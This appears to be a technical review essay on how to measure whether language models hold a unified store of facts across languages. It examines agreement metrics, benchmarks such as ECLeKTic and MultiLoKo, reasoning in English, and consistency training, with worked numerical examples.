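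RankC is closely related to accuracy in practice. Qi and colleagues present the two as independent, which is true in the sense that a model can score well on RankC without being right. But ranking the nine models in their full results by accuracy gives exactly the same order as ranking them by RankC. This is unsurprising, because whenever a model puts the right answer first in both languages, its first choices match.

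The study's other findings shaped much of the later research. RankC was higher for pairs of languages that shared more tokens. Across 53 languages, its correlation with shared vocabulary, measured in a separate set of translated texts, was 0.61 to 0.65, depending on the model. Its correlation with how closely the languages are related was 0.28 to 0.40. For example, when Qi and colleagues asked where David Cameron worked, BLOOM-3b's answer was London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian. The two versions of the question shared few tokens, although the languages are closely related and were the model's most consistent pair. Qi and colleagues concluded that facts may spread between languages mainly through shared pieces of words rather than through deeper representations.

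They also edited BLOOM-3b with six English prompts and checked whether the changes spread to other languages. After an edit that made Microsoft the model's English answer for where Steve Jobs worked, Microsoft had 88% of the combined weight of Microsoft and Apple in Spanish and 76% in Vietnamese, but only 19% in Hungarian and 9% in Greek. Spanish and Vietnamese had about twice the RankC scores with English of Hungarian and Greek, so consistency seemed to predict where an edit would spread. However, BLOOM-3b was also about twice as accurate in Spanish and Vietnamese, which could explain the difference equally well. A larger editing study by Ifergan and colleagues later found that some language pairs, such as Hebrew and Arabic, had high agreement but almost no spread.

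### One hundred questions in two languages

A made-up example shows how much of an agreement score can come from accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in languages A and B, with these results:

| | Right in B | Wrong in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in A | 57 | 23 | 80 |
| Wrong in A | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The model's accuracy is 80% in language A and 60% in language B. Of the 83 questions it answers correctly in at least one language, it answers 57 (69%) correctly in both. It answers another 17 incorrectly in both, so if we only ask whether each answer is right or wrong, the two languages agree on 57 + 17 = 74 of the 100 questions.

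That 74% needs to be compared with what was possible. As with Ohmer and colleagues' score, the 20-point difference in accuracy limits agreement to 80%. At the other end, suppose that getting a question right in A made the model no more likely to get it right in B. The expected agreement would then be

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

The model's agreement score is 18 points above the level expected by chance and only 6 below the ceiling. This looks like good evidence that the model uses the same knowledge in both languages.

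But the calculation assumes that all the questions are equally hard. Suppose the model has two unconnected stores, one for each language, and 50 of the questions are about famous facts that both stores contain. The other 50 are obscure. On these, the store for A is right 60% of the time and the store for B 20% of the time, independently of each other. The overall accuracies are still 80% and 60%. We would expect both stores to be right on 50 + 50 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 56 questions, and both to be wrong on 50 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 16. They would agree on 72 questions, just two fewer than in the example.

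We should therefore expect agreement well above chance from any model that learns famous facts more reliably than obscure ones, even if it learns them separately in each language. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing only questions of similar difficulty, which they could estimate, for instance, by counting how often each fact appears in the training text in each language. They can rarely make such counts for leading models, because developers seldom publish the text.

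### The same wrong answer twice

The table doesn't show what the model answered on the 17 questions it got wrong in both languages. Two models could have identical tables even if one gave the same wrong answer in both languages on 12 of those questions and the other did so on only 2. Their raw answer agreement would be 69% and 59%, but they would score the same on any metric that records only whether each answer is right or wrong.

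The first model's errors are much better evidence of a connection between the languages than its 57 shared right answers are. Separate stores can match on right answers because both learned from text about the same world. Ottawa is the capital of Canada in both English and Chinese text, for example. Separate stores are less likely to match on errors, because a question usually has only one right answer but many wrong ones. If a question has nine wrong options, all equally likely to be chosen, two separate stores that both get it wrong will choose the same one a ninth of the time. This gives about 2 matches in 17, which is what the second model has. The probability of 12 or more matches would be about one in 80 million.

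Some wrong answers are more likely than others. "Italian" is an obvious guess for the language of a film about an Italian-American family, and a model could produce that guess separately in English and Spanish. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. A model working through English gave the University of Buenos Aires as the place where the Argentine legal scholar Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree. The right answer is the National University of La Plata. Anyone who knew only that Stiglitz was an Argentine lawyer might well guess Buenos Aires, in any language.

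More precisely, let *p*ₖ be the probability that one store gives wrong answer *k* when it is wrong, and *q*ₖ the same for the other store. Two unconnected stores then give the same wrong answer with probability

Σ *p*ₖ*q*ₖ

If both stores give the most tempting wrong answer 84% of the time, the chance of a match is about 0.71, or 12 matches in 17. We should then expect the first model's record even from separate stores.

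A shared source can have the same effect. If an English web page contains a mistake and someone translates the page into Spanish, a model may learn the mistake once from each version. The two copies would match even if nothing inside the model connected them.

Researchers can partly check for both explanations. To find the common guess, they could ask the same kind of question about an invented person, such as an Argentine lawyer. If the model still answers Buenos Aires, its matching answers about Stiglitz are weak evidence of shared facts. Where the training text is public, they could also search it for the mistake in each language. A match on a peculiar error that passes both checks would be good evidence for shared facts, the middle grade of unity. It would not show whether the model draws the same conclusions from the fact in each language.

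### When a better method raises both scores

Accuracy also complicates attempts to make a model more consistent, because anything that produces more right answers will also produce more answers that match across languages. Diskind and colleagues found a way to separate gains in consistency from gains in accuracy.

The researchers wanted to get more facts out of models by having them work through other languages. For example, a model might translate a Japanese question into Spanish, answer it in Spanish and translate the answer back. In one of the most thorough versions, the model did this in 13 languages and the researchers took the majority answer. On a sample of facts from Ifergan and colleagues' test set, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 72.3%, and the share of answer pairs that matched across languages from 49.8% to 74.1%.

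To find how much of that second increase came from accuracy, Diskind and colleagues sorted the pairs into three states: both answers right, one right, and both wrong. They calculated how often pairs in each state matched under the old method, then applied those rates to the new method's mix of states:

*expected agreement* = Σₛ *P*_old(match | *s*) · *P*_new(*s*)

The result was 68.1%. The change in accuracy therefore accounts for 18.3 points of the 24.3-point increase, leaving 6.0 points unexplained. The unexplained part was 4.3 points when the model chose a single language to work through, and 1.7 points when it reasoned in the language of the question. Diskind and colleagues conclude that their method improves consistency beyond the effect of accuracy.

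Two right answers to the same question should match, and a right answer should not match a wrong one. So unless the automatic judge made many mistakes, nearly all of the 6-point rise in agreement must come from pairs in which both answers were wrong. The method seems to have moved the model away from the pattern with 2 matching errors in 17 and toward the pattern with 12.

In this case, the procedure itself could explain the consistency. Whether a question is in Bengali or French, the model works through it in the same 13 languages and takes a vote, so even 13 entirely separate stores of knowledge would tend to produce the same winner each time, right or wrong. Voting also removes some of the randomness in individual answers, which makes any two answers more likely to match. A comparison with 13 votes in the question's own language would show how much this matters, but the consistency results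 don't include one. The calculation separates consistency from accuracy, but it can't distinguish a shared store from a shared way of drawing on several stores.

### Facts that only one Wikipedia covers

One way to avoid the problem with famous facts is to ask about facts that a model could have learned in only one language. The benchmark *ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 languages in July 2023, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt. The model Gemini wrote a question from each article and translated it into the other 11 languages, and human annotators checked both the questions and the translations. The annotators also removed questions about general knowledge, such as scientific facts, and added missing context, so that a question about the TV series *Survivor*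 specified the Israeli version. This left 384 questions, each in 12 languages, for a total of 4,608.

The benchmark has two scores. *Overall success* is the share of all cases in which the model is right both in the source language, where the article exists, and in the target language. The *transfer score* considers only the questions that the model gets right in the source language:

*transfer score* = (right in source and target) / (right in source)

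If A were the source language in the example above, overall success would be 57% and the transfer score 57/80, or 71%.

In the original tests, Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best overall success, at 41.6%, with a transfer score of 65.0%. GPT-4o had a lower overall success, 38.8%, but a higher transfer score, 67.0%. The best small open model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 8.7% and 40.3%. *ECLeKTic*, Google Research's web page for the benchmark, later reported an overall success of 52.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

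*Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) ran the benchmark on 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. It found no clear improvement over time in knowledge transfer, even though the newer models had improved on tests of reasoning. It also found that the transfer score is flawed, since it can rise just because a model becomes more reliable in the source language.

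The reason is that a model may answer the same question correctly on some attempts and not on others. Let *s* be the share of attempts that are right in the source language and *t* the share in the target language. Averaged over questions, the transfer score is

E[*s* · *t*] / E[*s*]

Suppose the model does equally well in both languages on every question, so that *t* = *s*. If *s* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the transfer score is (1/3) / (1/2), or 67%. So a model with no disadvantage in the target language can appear to lose a third of its knowledge in transfer. GPT-4o also scored 67%, and some of its missing third could have come from unreliable recall rather than a barrier between languages. But its answers may have been much more reliable than in this example, so the score doesn't show that it transferred everything.

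Bajpai and colleagues propose a different measure, the Hardness Adjusted Transfer score. They ask each question ten times in every language and fit the line *t* = *ms*, where *s* is the model's accuracy in the source language and *t* is its accuracy in the target language. The slope *m* is the score, and a slope of 1 means that the model does equally well in both languages. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has a higher value on ECLeKTic's transfer score than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B (61% compared with 53.5%), but both models have a slope of about 0.82. The larger model answered more questions correctly in the source language, and about the same proportion carried over to the target language. The slope is harder to estimate, with margins of error of roughly 10 to 30%, compared with about 5% for the transfer score.

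Across all 20 models, the score averaged 79% when the two languages shared a script and 62% when they didn't. The two reasoning benchmarks showed almost no gap, perhaps because they don't require a model to recognize an unfamiliar name in another alphabet.

Goldman and colleagues also tested what kind of help a model needs. When they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a general hint to use its knowledge from other languages, its overall success rate barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.3%. Naming the source language raised it to 41.4%, and adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 47.4%. Putting the relevant text from the article in the prompt, still in the source language, raised it to 94.3%. The model could therefore easily read the fact in one language and state it in another, but it often couldn't recall the fact when the question came in a language other than the source.

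ECLeKTic tests for shared facts more directly than any ordinary agreement score, but a model could do well on it without a unified world model. Goldman and colleagues acknowledge that a model might store its knowledge separately in each language and translate it when it answers. Diskind and colleagues explicitly prompted models to do something like this. When a model was told to work out which language was most likely to contain the answer and then to answer in that language, its accuracy on ECLeKTic questions rose from 38.4% to 53.1%. Combining 13 such attempts raised it to 59.3%. A model trained to do this without writing out the steps could get a high score even if it had 12 separate stores of knowledge, one for each language, as long as it was good at selecting the right one.

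Some questions also contain clues to their answers. For example, one German question is which country AFN Bremerhaven was located in. A model that has never heard of this broadcaster can still answer correctly if it knows that Bremerhaven is in Germany, a fact that appears in text in many languages. Making this reasonable inference in Korean requires some shared concepts or at least a Korean copy of the fact about Bremerhaven, but it doesn't require the model to transfer anything it read about the broadcaster.

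A fact can also appear in a language's training text even if that language has no Wikipedia article about it. For example, English-speaking film fans may well have discussed Brad Pitt's German voice actor online. Later models may even have learned the questions and answers directly, since these are now public in all 12 languages.

### Removing the facts from the training text

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled the training data so they didn't have to guess what a model had read. They took a small model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, after removing certain facts from the Persian text. In the strictest version, they deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts. If the resulting model knows in Persian that Albert Einstein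 died in Princeton, it can't have learned this from a Persian sentence about Einstein.

Oji and colleagues also dealt with easy guesses. The model had to choose among five answers, and they wrote two sets of wrong options. One set was random, so the options for an Iranian poet's birthplace might include only one Iranian city, which the model could pick from the poet's name alone. In the harder set, all the options were plausible, such as five Iranian cities. Random options made transfer look much better than it was. With the harder options and the strictest removal, most of the facts the model knew in English did not transfer to Persian.

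Deleting only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer left clues to the fact in the remaining text. ECLeKTic may have the same problem, because it relies on the much looser assumption that a missing article means the knowledge is missing too.

Transfer also depended heavily on how often the English text mentioned a subject. Facts about Persian subjects, which were far rarer in English, transferred at close to chance, although facts about the most frequently mentioned of these subjects transferred moderately well. So even a test that uses facts from a single language has to account for how well the model learned them in that language.

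This is the cleanest test of shared facts described here, but it covers only one model, which has just 572 million parameters and learned its two languages one after the other. Those languages, English and Persian, share neither a script nor much vocabulary. Larger models that learn many languages together may do better. The method is also impractical for most leading models, because few outsiders could retrain one. For open models whose training text isn't available, researchers have to use knowledge editing or activation patching, which have their own problems.

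Neither ECLeKTic nor the Persian experiment tests for shared use, because both ask only for the fact itself. A stricter test would ask a question whose answer depends on the fact. For example, if only German text says that Meister dubs Brad Pitt, researchers could ask in Korean whether two German-dubbed films have the same lead voice, without mentioning Meister. A model that could name Meister in Korean but not answer this question would have transferred the fact as an isolated answer.

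### Drawing up a map of a house

Another approach avoids stored facts. The household scenes that Pan and colleagues described to models in eight languages are part of MentalMap, a benchmark that uses 100 simulated houses, so the researchers know where everything is. At the hardest level, the model has to produce a graph of the scene, with a point for each object and a link from each object to whatever contains it. Depending on the task, the graph has to show the scene as described, as it would be after an action, or as it would be if something had been different.

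An ordinary agreement score compares single answers, whereas a model that draws a graph has to make many connected claims. A lucky guess about where the mug is won't help it get the rest of the kitchen right. The table shows average scores on the graph tasks for four of the models, none of which is among today's best models.

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Thai | Arabic | Average of 8 languages |
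|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 81.9 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 87.5 | 97.2 | 77.6 | 93.8 | 75.4 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.7 | 68.5 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 59.8 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 64.2 | 60.8 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 56.3 |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B built nearly complete graphs from English descriptions but did much worse in Arabic. Gemma did better in Spanish and Thai than in English, so a general advantage for English can't explain all the differences.

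These scores are more generous than they look. For each graph, Pan and colleagues calculate

*score* = 0.05 *v*₁ + 0.05 *v*₂ + 0.20 *F*_objects + 0.55 *F*_links + 0.15 *r*

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are 1 if the output has the right format, the two *F* terms measure how many objects and links are correct, and *r* is the share of links with the right label. There is only one right label, "contained in". A model can therefore collect 0.45 for a properly formatted graph that lists all the right objects but puts every one of them in the wrong place. The separate scores for links are more informative. In English, Llama-3.1-8B scored 87% for identifying the objects but only 53% for saying what contained them. GPT-4o scored 97% and 88%.

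Of the three grades of unity, the benchmark comes closest to testing shared use, because it tests whether a model can draw the same conclusions from the same information in every language. It can't test for shared facts, since the description supplies them all. A model could also draw the scene as described without shared use, because this mostly requires turning sentences like "the mug is in the sink" into links, which it could have learned to do separately in each language. The tasks about changed scenes are harder to pass this way, but a model might still have separate English and Thai procedures for tracking what moved.

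A low score doesn't prove that a world model is missing either. In another part of the benchmark, models had to say how the scene would look from a different position. No model averaged more than 30% across the eight languages. But Pan and colleagues also gave a sample of these questions to native speakers, at least three per language, who scored zero in every language. The participants couldn't take notes, and skipped questions counted as wrong. People have some model of how rooms look from different positions, so the test must also demand a lot of memory.

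The benchmark could provide better evidence of unity if researchers compared a model's graphs across languages as well as with the true scene. GPT-4o's average graph scores in German and Thai are similar (69% and 72%), but it might be making the same mistakes in both languages or completely different ones. Matching mistakes would be especially informative because the houses are computer-generated. A model might have read the same error about a famous person in two languages, but it is unlikely to have done so for one of these houses.

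A model could still make the same mistake in both languages by defaulting to a likely place, such as the kitchen for a misplaced mug. The wording could also mislead the model in the same way in both languages, because each translation describes the same scene. Researchers could reduce both problems by putting objects in unlikely places and changing the order of the description between languages. If a model is then told that the mug is in the bathtub, but places it in the same wardrobe in both German and Thai, separate procedures for each language would be a poor explanation.

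## Whether stronger models agree more, and why

Stronger models tend to give matching answers across languages more often than weaker ones, though there are many exceptions. A stronger model may have learned more facts in every language, so more of its answers match because they are correct. It may also reason in one language, usually English, and translate the result. Or it may use the same stored facts across languages more often than a weaker model does. Agreement scores can rise in all three cases, but only the third would mean that the model's world model had become more unified.

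### More knowledge without more agreement

A model can learn many more facts without becoming more consistent. For *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), native speakers wrote 500 questions in each of 31 languages about topics of mainly local interest, such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden. Human translators put the questions into English. Of the questions Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, it answered 45% correctly in both. The figure was 46% for the 405B version, which is almost six times as large. GPT-4o scored 45% and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 46%.

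The larger Llama answered 34% of the questions correctly in the local languages, compared with 27% for the smaller one. But its lead was only about 4 points when the same questions were asked in English. This suggests that many of the larger model's additional facts were available mainly in the local language. Hupkes and Bogoychev warn that such figures can't establish which model transfers knowledge best, because a model's training data may also have included some of the local facts in English.

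On simpler facts, agreement does rise with model size. *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models in 61 languages and counted how often a model chose the same option in two languages, whether or not it was right. The table shows results on the factual questions. The last column gives the agreement expected from two unconnected stores of facts with the same accuracy, if each guessed evenly among nine wrong answers when wrong.

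| Model | Accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) | Expected from unconnected stores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 41.7 | 40.6 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.6 | 51.4 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.6 | 58.7 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7 | 61.0 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 66.2 | 46 |

Agreement is about 20 points above the expected level in every row, which suggests that the larger models agree more only because they know more. But the larger models have less room to exceed the expected level. The excess is 25% of the available room for the smallest Gemma and 37% for GPT-4o, so some increase in sharing is possible. The comparison with GPT-4o is also imperfect, because GPT-4o had to write its answers, whereas Han and colleagues ranked the answer options by probability for the other models.

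A weak model can be consistent across languages just because it gives the same answer to most questions. On a test of whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Gemma 3 1B agreed with itself across languages 86% of the time but was right only 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three options. It probably gave almost every question the same label. Accuracy and agreement were both 42% for the 4B version and both 77% for the 27B version. So as accuracy improved, agreement first fell and then rose.

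Han and colleagues interpret low consistency as a sign of fragmented representations. They also note that GPT-4o was more accurate but less consistent than the Gemma models on two difficult tests. On one of these, the science test GPQA, GPT-4o's answers matched across languages 47% of the time, compared with 64% for Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, though it seems unlikely that the tiny model has the more unified understanding of science.

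### Trivia and repeated sampling in 2026

More recent studies still find plenty of inconsistency. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 open models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, on 3,300 quiz questions in six European languages. On average, a model was right in some languages and wrong in others on 52% of the questions.

Guessing alone could produce a figure as high as 52%. Each question had four options, and the models' average accuracy was about 48%. A model could reach that by knowing 30% of the answers in every language and guessing the rest. If its guesses in the six languages were independent, it would be right in some languages and wrong in others on 58% of the questions. The 52% therefore doesn't show that the models knew facts in one language that they couldn't recall in another.

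Differences in accuracy between languages are better evidence. Aya-32B, one of the strongest models in the test, got 69% right in French but only 61% in Spanish and Dutch. With 3,300 questions, lucky guesses are very unlikely to produce a gap that large. Mosolova and Seddah found that models with more than 20 billion parameters were usually more accurate, but several still varied noticeably between languages.

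Open questions are harder to answer by guessing. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* measures the distance between the distributions of a model's repeated answers in two languages. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. Across four open models, the average distance was 0.13 for capitals but 0.41 for people's occupations. Two batches of ten answers in the same language would also differ somewhat, especially when there are many reasonable answers.

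Many of these differences also needn't be contradictions. By design, the test included facts with several right answers, such as the citizenship of the chess player Boris Spassky, who was a citizen of both Russia and France. When an English prompt told Gemma 3 12B to adopt the perspective of a typical person in Bulgaria, Germany or Spain, its answers usually moved toward those it gave in that country's language. For one set of German questions, the distance between the English and German answers fell from 0.52 to 0.40. The study concludes that inconsistency comes at least partly from which answer the model selects, rather than which answers it has learned. This favors a shared store, although some of the change could also come from the model guessing what a typical German would say.

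The comparison by Bajpai and colleagues includes some newer models, but it measures transfer rather than agreement. On each of three benchmarks, accuracy in the source language explained more than 94% of the variation in accuracy in the target languages, so models that did better in the target languages were usually just better overall. After adjustment for this, transfer on a test of knowledge and reasoning rose from 58% for Gemma 3 1B to 77% for the 27B version. Transfer on ECLeKTic, which uses facts that only one language's Wikipedia covers, leveled off as models grew. Larger models therefore seem better at applying the same skills in many languages, but there is less evidence that they share more facts across languages.

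None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. GPT-5.4 was highly consistent on the Swiss ballot proposals, but those required political choices rather than factual recall.

### Reasoning in English

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in English even when the question is in another language. Such a model could give the same answer to a question asked in two languages because it reasons in English both times.

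Piper (2025) raised this possibility in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* after testing ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Piper asked each model 15 questions, three times each, in English, French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. The questions were based on the World Values Survey and concerned values and personal advice rather than facts. The answers were mostly very similar. In every language, for example, the models told a woman whose husband had hit her that it was not her fault. Among the exceptions, DeepSeek tended to discourage a user from attending a protest when asked in Chinese but not in English. Answers to open-ended questions varied more than answers to agree-or-disagree questions.

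Piper collected most of the answers through an API but tried a few questions in a chat window. There, Claude Sonnet 4.5's visible reasoning was in English, and it then replied in the user's language. Piper suggests that if the other models also reasoned in English, this would explain why the answers were so uniform.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. It is unclear whether Claude reasoned the same way when answering the automated queries. ChatGPT-4o was not one of OpenAI's reasoning models, so hidden reasoning in English is unlikely to explain its answers. Companies also train chatbots to express certain values, which could make their advice similar in every language without any translation.

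Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested the effect of the reasoning language directly. They first asked models to reason in the language of the question, but the models often reasoned in English anyway. They then wrote the first sentence of the model's reasoning in the required language and let the model continue, which usually got it to reason in that language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing would give 25%. In the "asked" columns, the models reasoned mostly in English except when the question was in Chinese.

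| Language of question | Qwen3-14B, asked | Qwen3-14B, forced | R1-Llama-70B, asked | R1-Llama-70B, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77 | 71 | 84 | 86 |
| Chinese | 71 | 70 | 76 | 76 |
| Bengali | 69 | 52 | 51 | 62 |
| Swahili | 48 | 24 | 63 | 62 |
| Yoruba | 42 | 20 | 40 | 36 |

Qwen3-14B scored 8 points lower on Bengali questions than on English ones when it could reason in English, and 19 points lower when it had to reason in Bengali. Reasoning in English had concealed much of its difficulty with Bengali. But R1-Llama-70B did better on Bengali questions when it reasoned in Bengali than when it reasoned in English.

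Zhao and colleagues also copied a model's written reasoning from a run in one language into a run in another and had the model answer immediately. Its accuracy still depended on the language of the question. Larger models relied less on their written reasoning, so the visible English text may not determine their answers. R1-Llama-70B was more accurate than the smaller R1-Qwen-32B but less consistent across languages, which is another exception to the idea that stronger models agree more.

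Other studies suggest that the effect of reasoning in a language other than English depends on the language and the task. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a model trained to reason mainly in English usually lost no more than one or two points when made to reason in another widely used language, though the strictest method of controlling the language gave the worst accuracy. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) describes training models with rewards for reasoning either in English or in the question's language. Both rewards largely controlled which language the models reasoned in, and reasoning in English led to better performance. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites work in which reasoning in the question's language reduced accuracy on difficult reasoning tasks but improved it on questions about culture.

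The language of a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. *Think Natively* (2025) presents a method that uses a model's own English reasoning to train its reasoning in other languages. A model trained this way might write in Korean but follow steps it learned from its English solutions.

### One route or one store

Suppose a model translates every question into English, recalls the answer in English and translates it back. It then uses the same stored link from Canada to Ottawa whether the question is in English or Chinese, and it can reason from that link in the same way. As long as it works like this, it behaves like a model with a unified world model.

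However, translation doesn't reconcile what the model has learned in different languages. If it has learned from Chinese text that Toronto is Canada's capital, the mistake may reappear when it answers without reasoning or reasons in Chinese. Similarly, a person who looks everything up in one English encyclopedia could give consistent answers in two languages, even if what they remember in one language conflicts with what they remember in the other.

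Working only in English could also make a model less accurate. On MultiLoKo's questions, Llama 3.1 405B could reach perfect agreement by giving its English answer every time, but its accuracy would be about 28% instead of the 34% it gets in the local languages. A model with a single store of knowledge that it could use well from every language would have both the perfect agreement and the higher accuracy. Diskind and colleagues also found that a model recalled more facts when it first identified the language most likely to give it the answer, a step it wouldn't need if it could recall everything it knew through English.

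It is therefore reasonable to call such a model unified in how it answers, but not in what it has stored. To test whether its stored facts are shared too, researchers could compare its answers with reasoning turned off and with reasoning forced into different languages. They could also ask in English about facts that appeared only in German in its training data, since translating the question into English would not help if the fact were available only in German. If the answers agreed in all these conditions, translation into English would be a poor explanation for the agreement.

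### Training models to agree

Developers can also train for consistency directly. von Rad and colleagues built PolyFact, a set of 58,807 multiple-choice facts in 12 languages. They compared four training methods on two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2, which had learned mainly from English text, and Qwen2.5, which had learned from more languages. Before this additional training, OLMo-2 answered only 1.7% of the facts correctly in all 12 languages, and Qwen2.5 only 5.3%.

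Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on the correct answers. Direct consistency optimization (DCO) trains it to give similar probabilities to the same options in every language, without telling it which one is right. CM-Align uses the model's English answers as a reference for the other languages. The researchers' own method, a version of the reinforcement learning technique GRPO, rewards correct answers and adds a bonus when the model is right in all 12 languages.

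The table shows the change in percentage points after training. Accuracy is for the nine PolyFact languages that the researchers class as high-resource, meaning plenty of text is available in them. RankC measures how similarly the model ranks the options in different languages. The "no options" columns give accuracy on KLAR, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

| Method | OLMo-2 accuracy | OLMo-2 RankC | OLMo-2, no options | Qwen2.5 accuracy | Qwen2.5 RankC | Qwen2.5, no options |
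|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +4.1 | −0.6 | +1.3 | +6.9 | +3.3 | +2.8 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +5.9 | +6.3 | +5.2 | +5.9 | −0.6 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +1.6 | +11.8 | +2.9 | +1.1 | +5.6 |
| GRPO | +2.7 | −0.1 | +8.4 | +5.2 | +1.6 | +9.4 |

No method was best on every measure. SFT made OLMo-2 more accurate but no more consistent, which von Rad and colleagues take as a sign that it memorized the test format separately in each language. DCO raised RankC the most in both models, but Qwen2.5 became no better at recalling facts without answer options. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that DCO mostly shifts probability among answers the model could already produce.

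Their analysis of Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 also associates GRPO with less specialization of neurons in particular languages, as we would expect if the languages had begun to share more internally. This evidence is only correlational, and GRPO hardly changed the consistency score, RankC, on PolyFact. The signs of greater sharing therefore did not coincide with the largest gain in consistency.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on three models and tested whether the gains carried over to other tasks. DCO was again the most reliable, raising RankC by 6 to 20 points on the tasks it trained on, but accuracy didn't always rise too. Training Gemma 3 4B on pairs of languages with a general-knowledge test raised RankC by 12.1 points and lowered accuracy by 0.4.

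The gains mostly did not transfer to other tasks. Training on simple facts made little difference to consistency on the general-knowledge test. Training with DCO on commonsense questions raised it by 4 to 7 points, probably in part because both tests asked for an option letter. Qi and colleagues conclude that large gains on the trained task do not mean that a model's knowledge has become more consistent in general.

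RankC can mislead because it can rise even when a model's answers get much worse. INCLINE adjusts a model's internal states while it answers, without further training, to make them more like the states for English. After Qi and colleagues fitted it on simple facts and applied it to Aya-Expanse-8B on the general-knowledge test, RankC rose by 26.5 points and accuracy fell by 27.2 points. The model had begun to choose the same letter for nearly every question, and its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

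Consistency training could also erase differences that should remain. Someone who asks in Japanese whether to leave a tip should usually get a different answer from someone who asks in English. Qi and colleagues found little damage of this kind. They tested Qwen2.5 on 100 questions whose right answers differ between English and Chinese and 60 whose right answers differ between English and Persian. After training with DCO or a method that favors the English answer, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points and sometimes rose. On open-ended questions about everyday life, the largest drop after DCO was 4.3 points, for Gemma 3's answers in languages other than English.

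The damage may have been limited because the transfer was limited. Simple classifiers could tell the questions with culture-dependent answers from the others, using either the words in the questions or the models' internal states, so training on one kind of question may have had little effect on the other. Qi and colleagues caution that the classifiers might have relied on superficial differences in wording, in which case their success would not show that the models recognize when an answer depends on culture.

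### When the score becomes the goal

A high consistency score is evidence of a unified world model only to the extent that unified models are more likely to get one than models that store facts separately for each language. Training for consistency weakens this evidence because it can also raise the scores of models with separate stores, even if it sometimes makes a model more unified.

Suppose that, before any consistency training, 90% of unified models and 30% of models with separate stores would score high. A high score would then triple the odds that a model is unified. If training raises those figures to 95% and 85%, a high score multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, because models with separate stores can learn to make their stores match on the kinds of questions developers use.

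A similar problem arises if developers never train on the score but release whichever version of a model scores best, because that version may agree across languages for reasons unrelated to shared facts. Translating training questions into many languages can also raise agreement, because the model can then learn each answer separately in each language.

Tests that the training did not target remain more informative. They could use new facts and new formats, as KLAR does for models trained on PolyFact's multiple-choice questions. Researchers could also use knowledge editing after consistency training. If an edit made in English worked for new English phrasings but left the Chinese answer unchanged, the earlier agreement might have come from two separate stores of knowledge that training had made to match.
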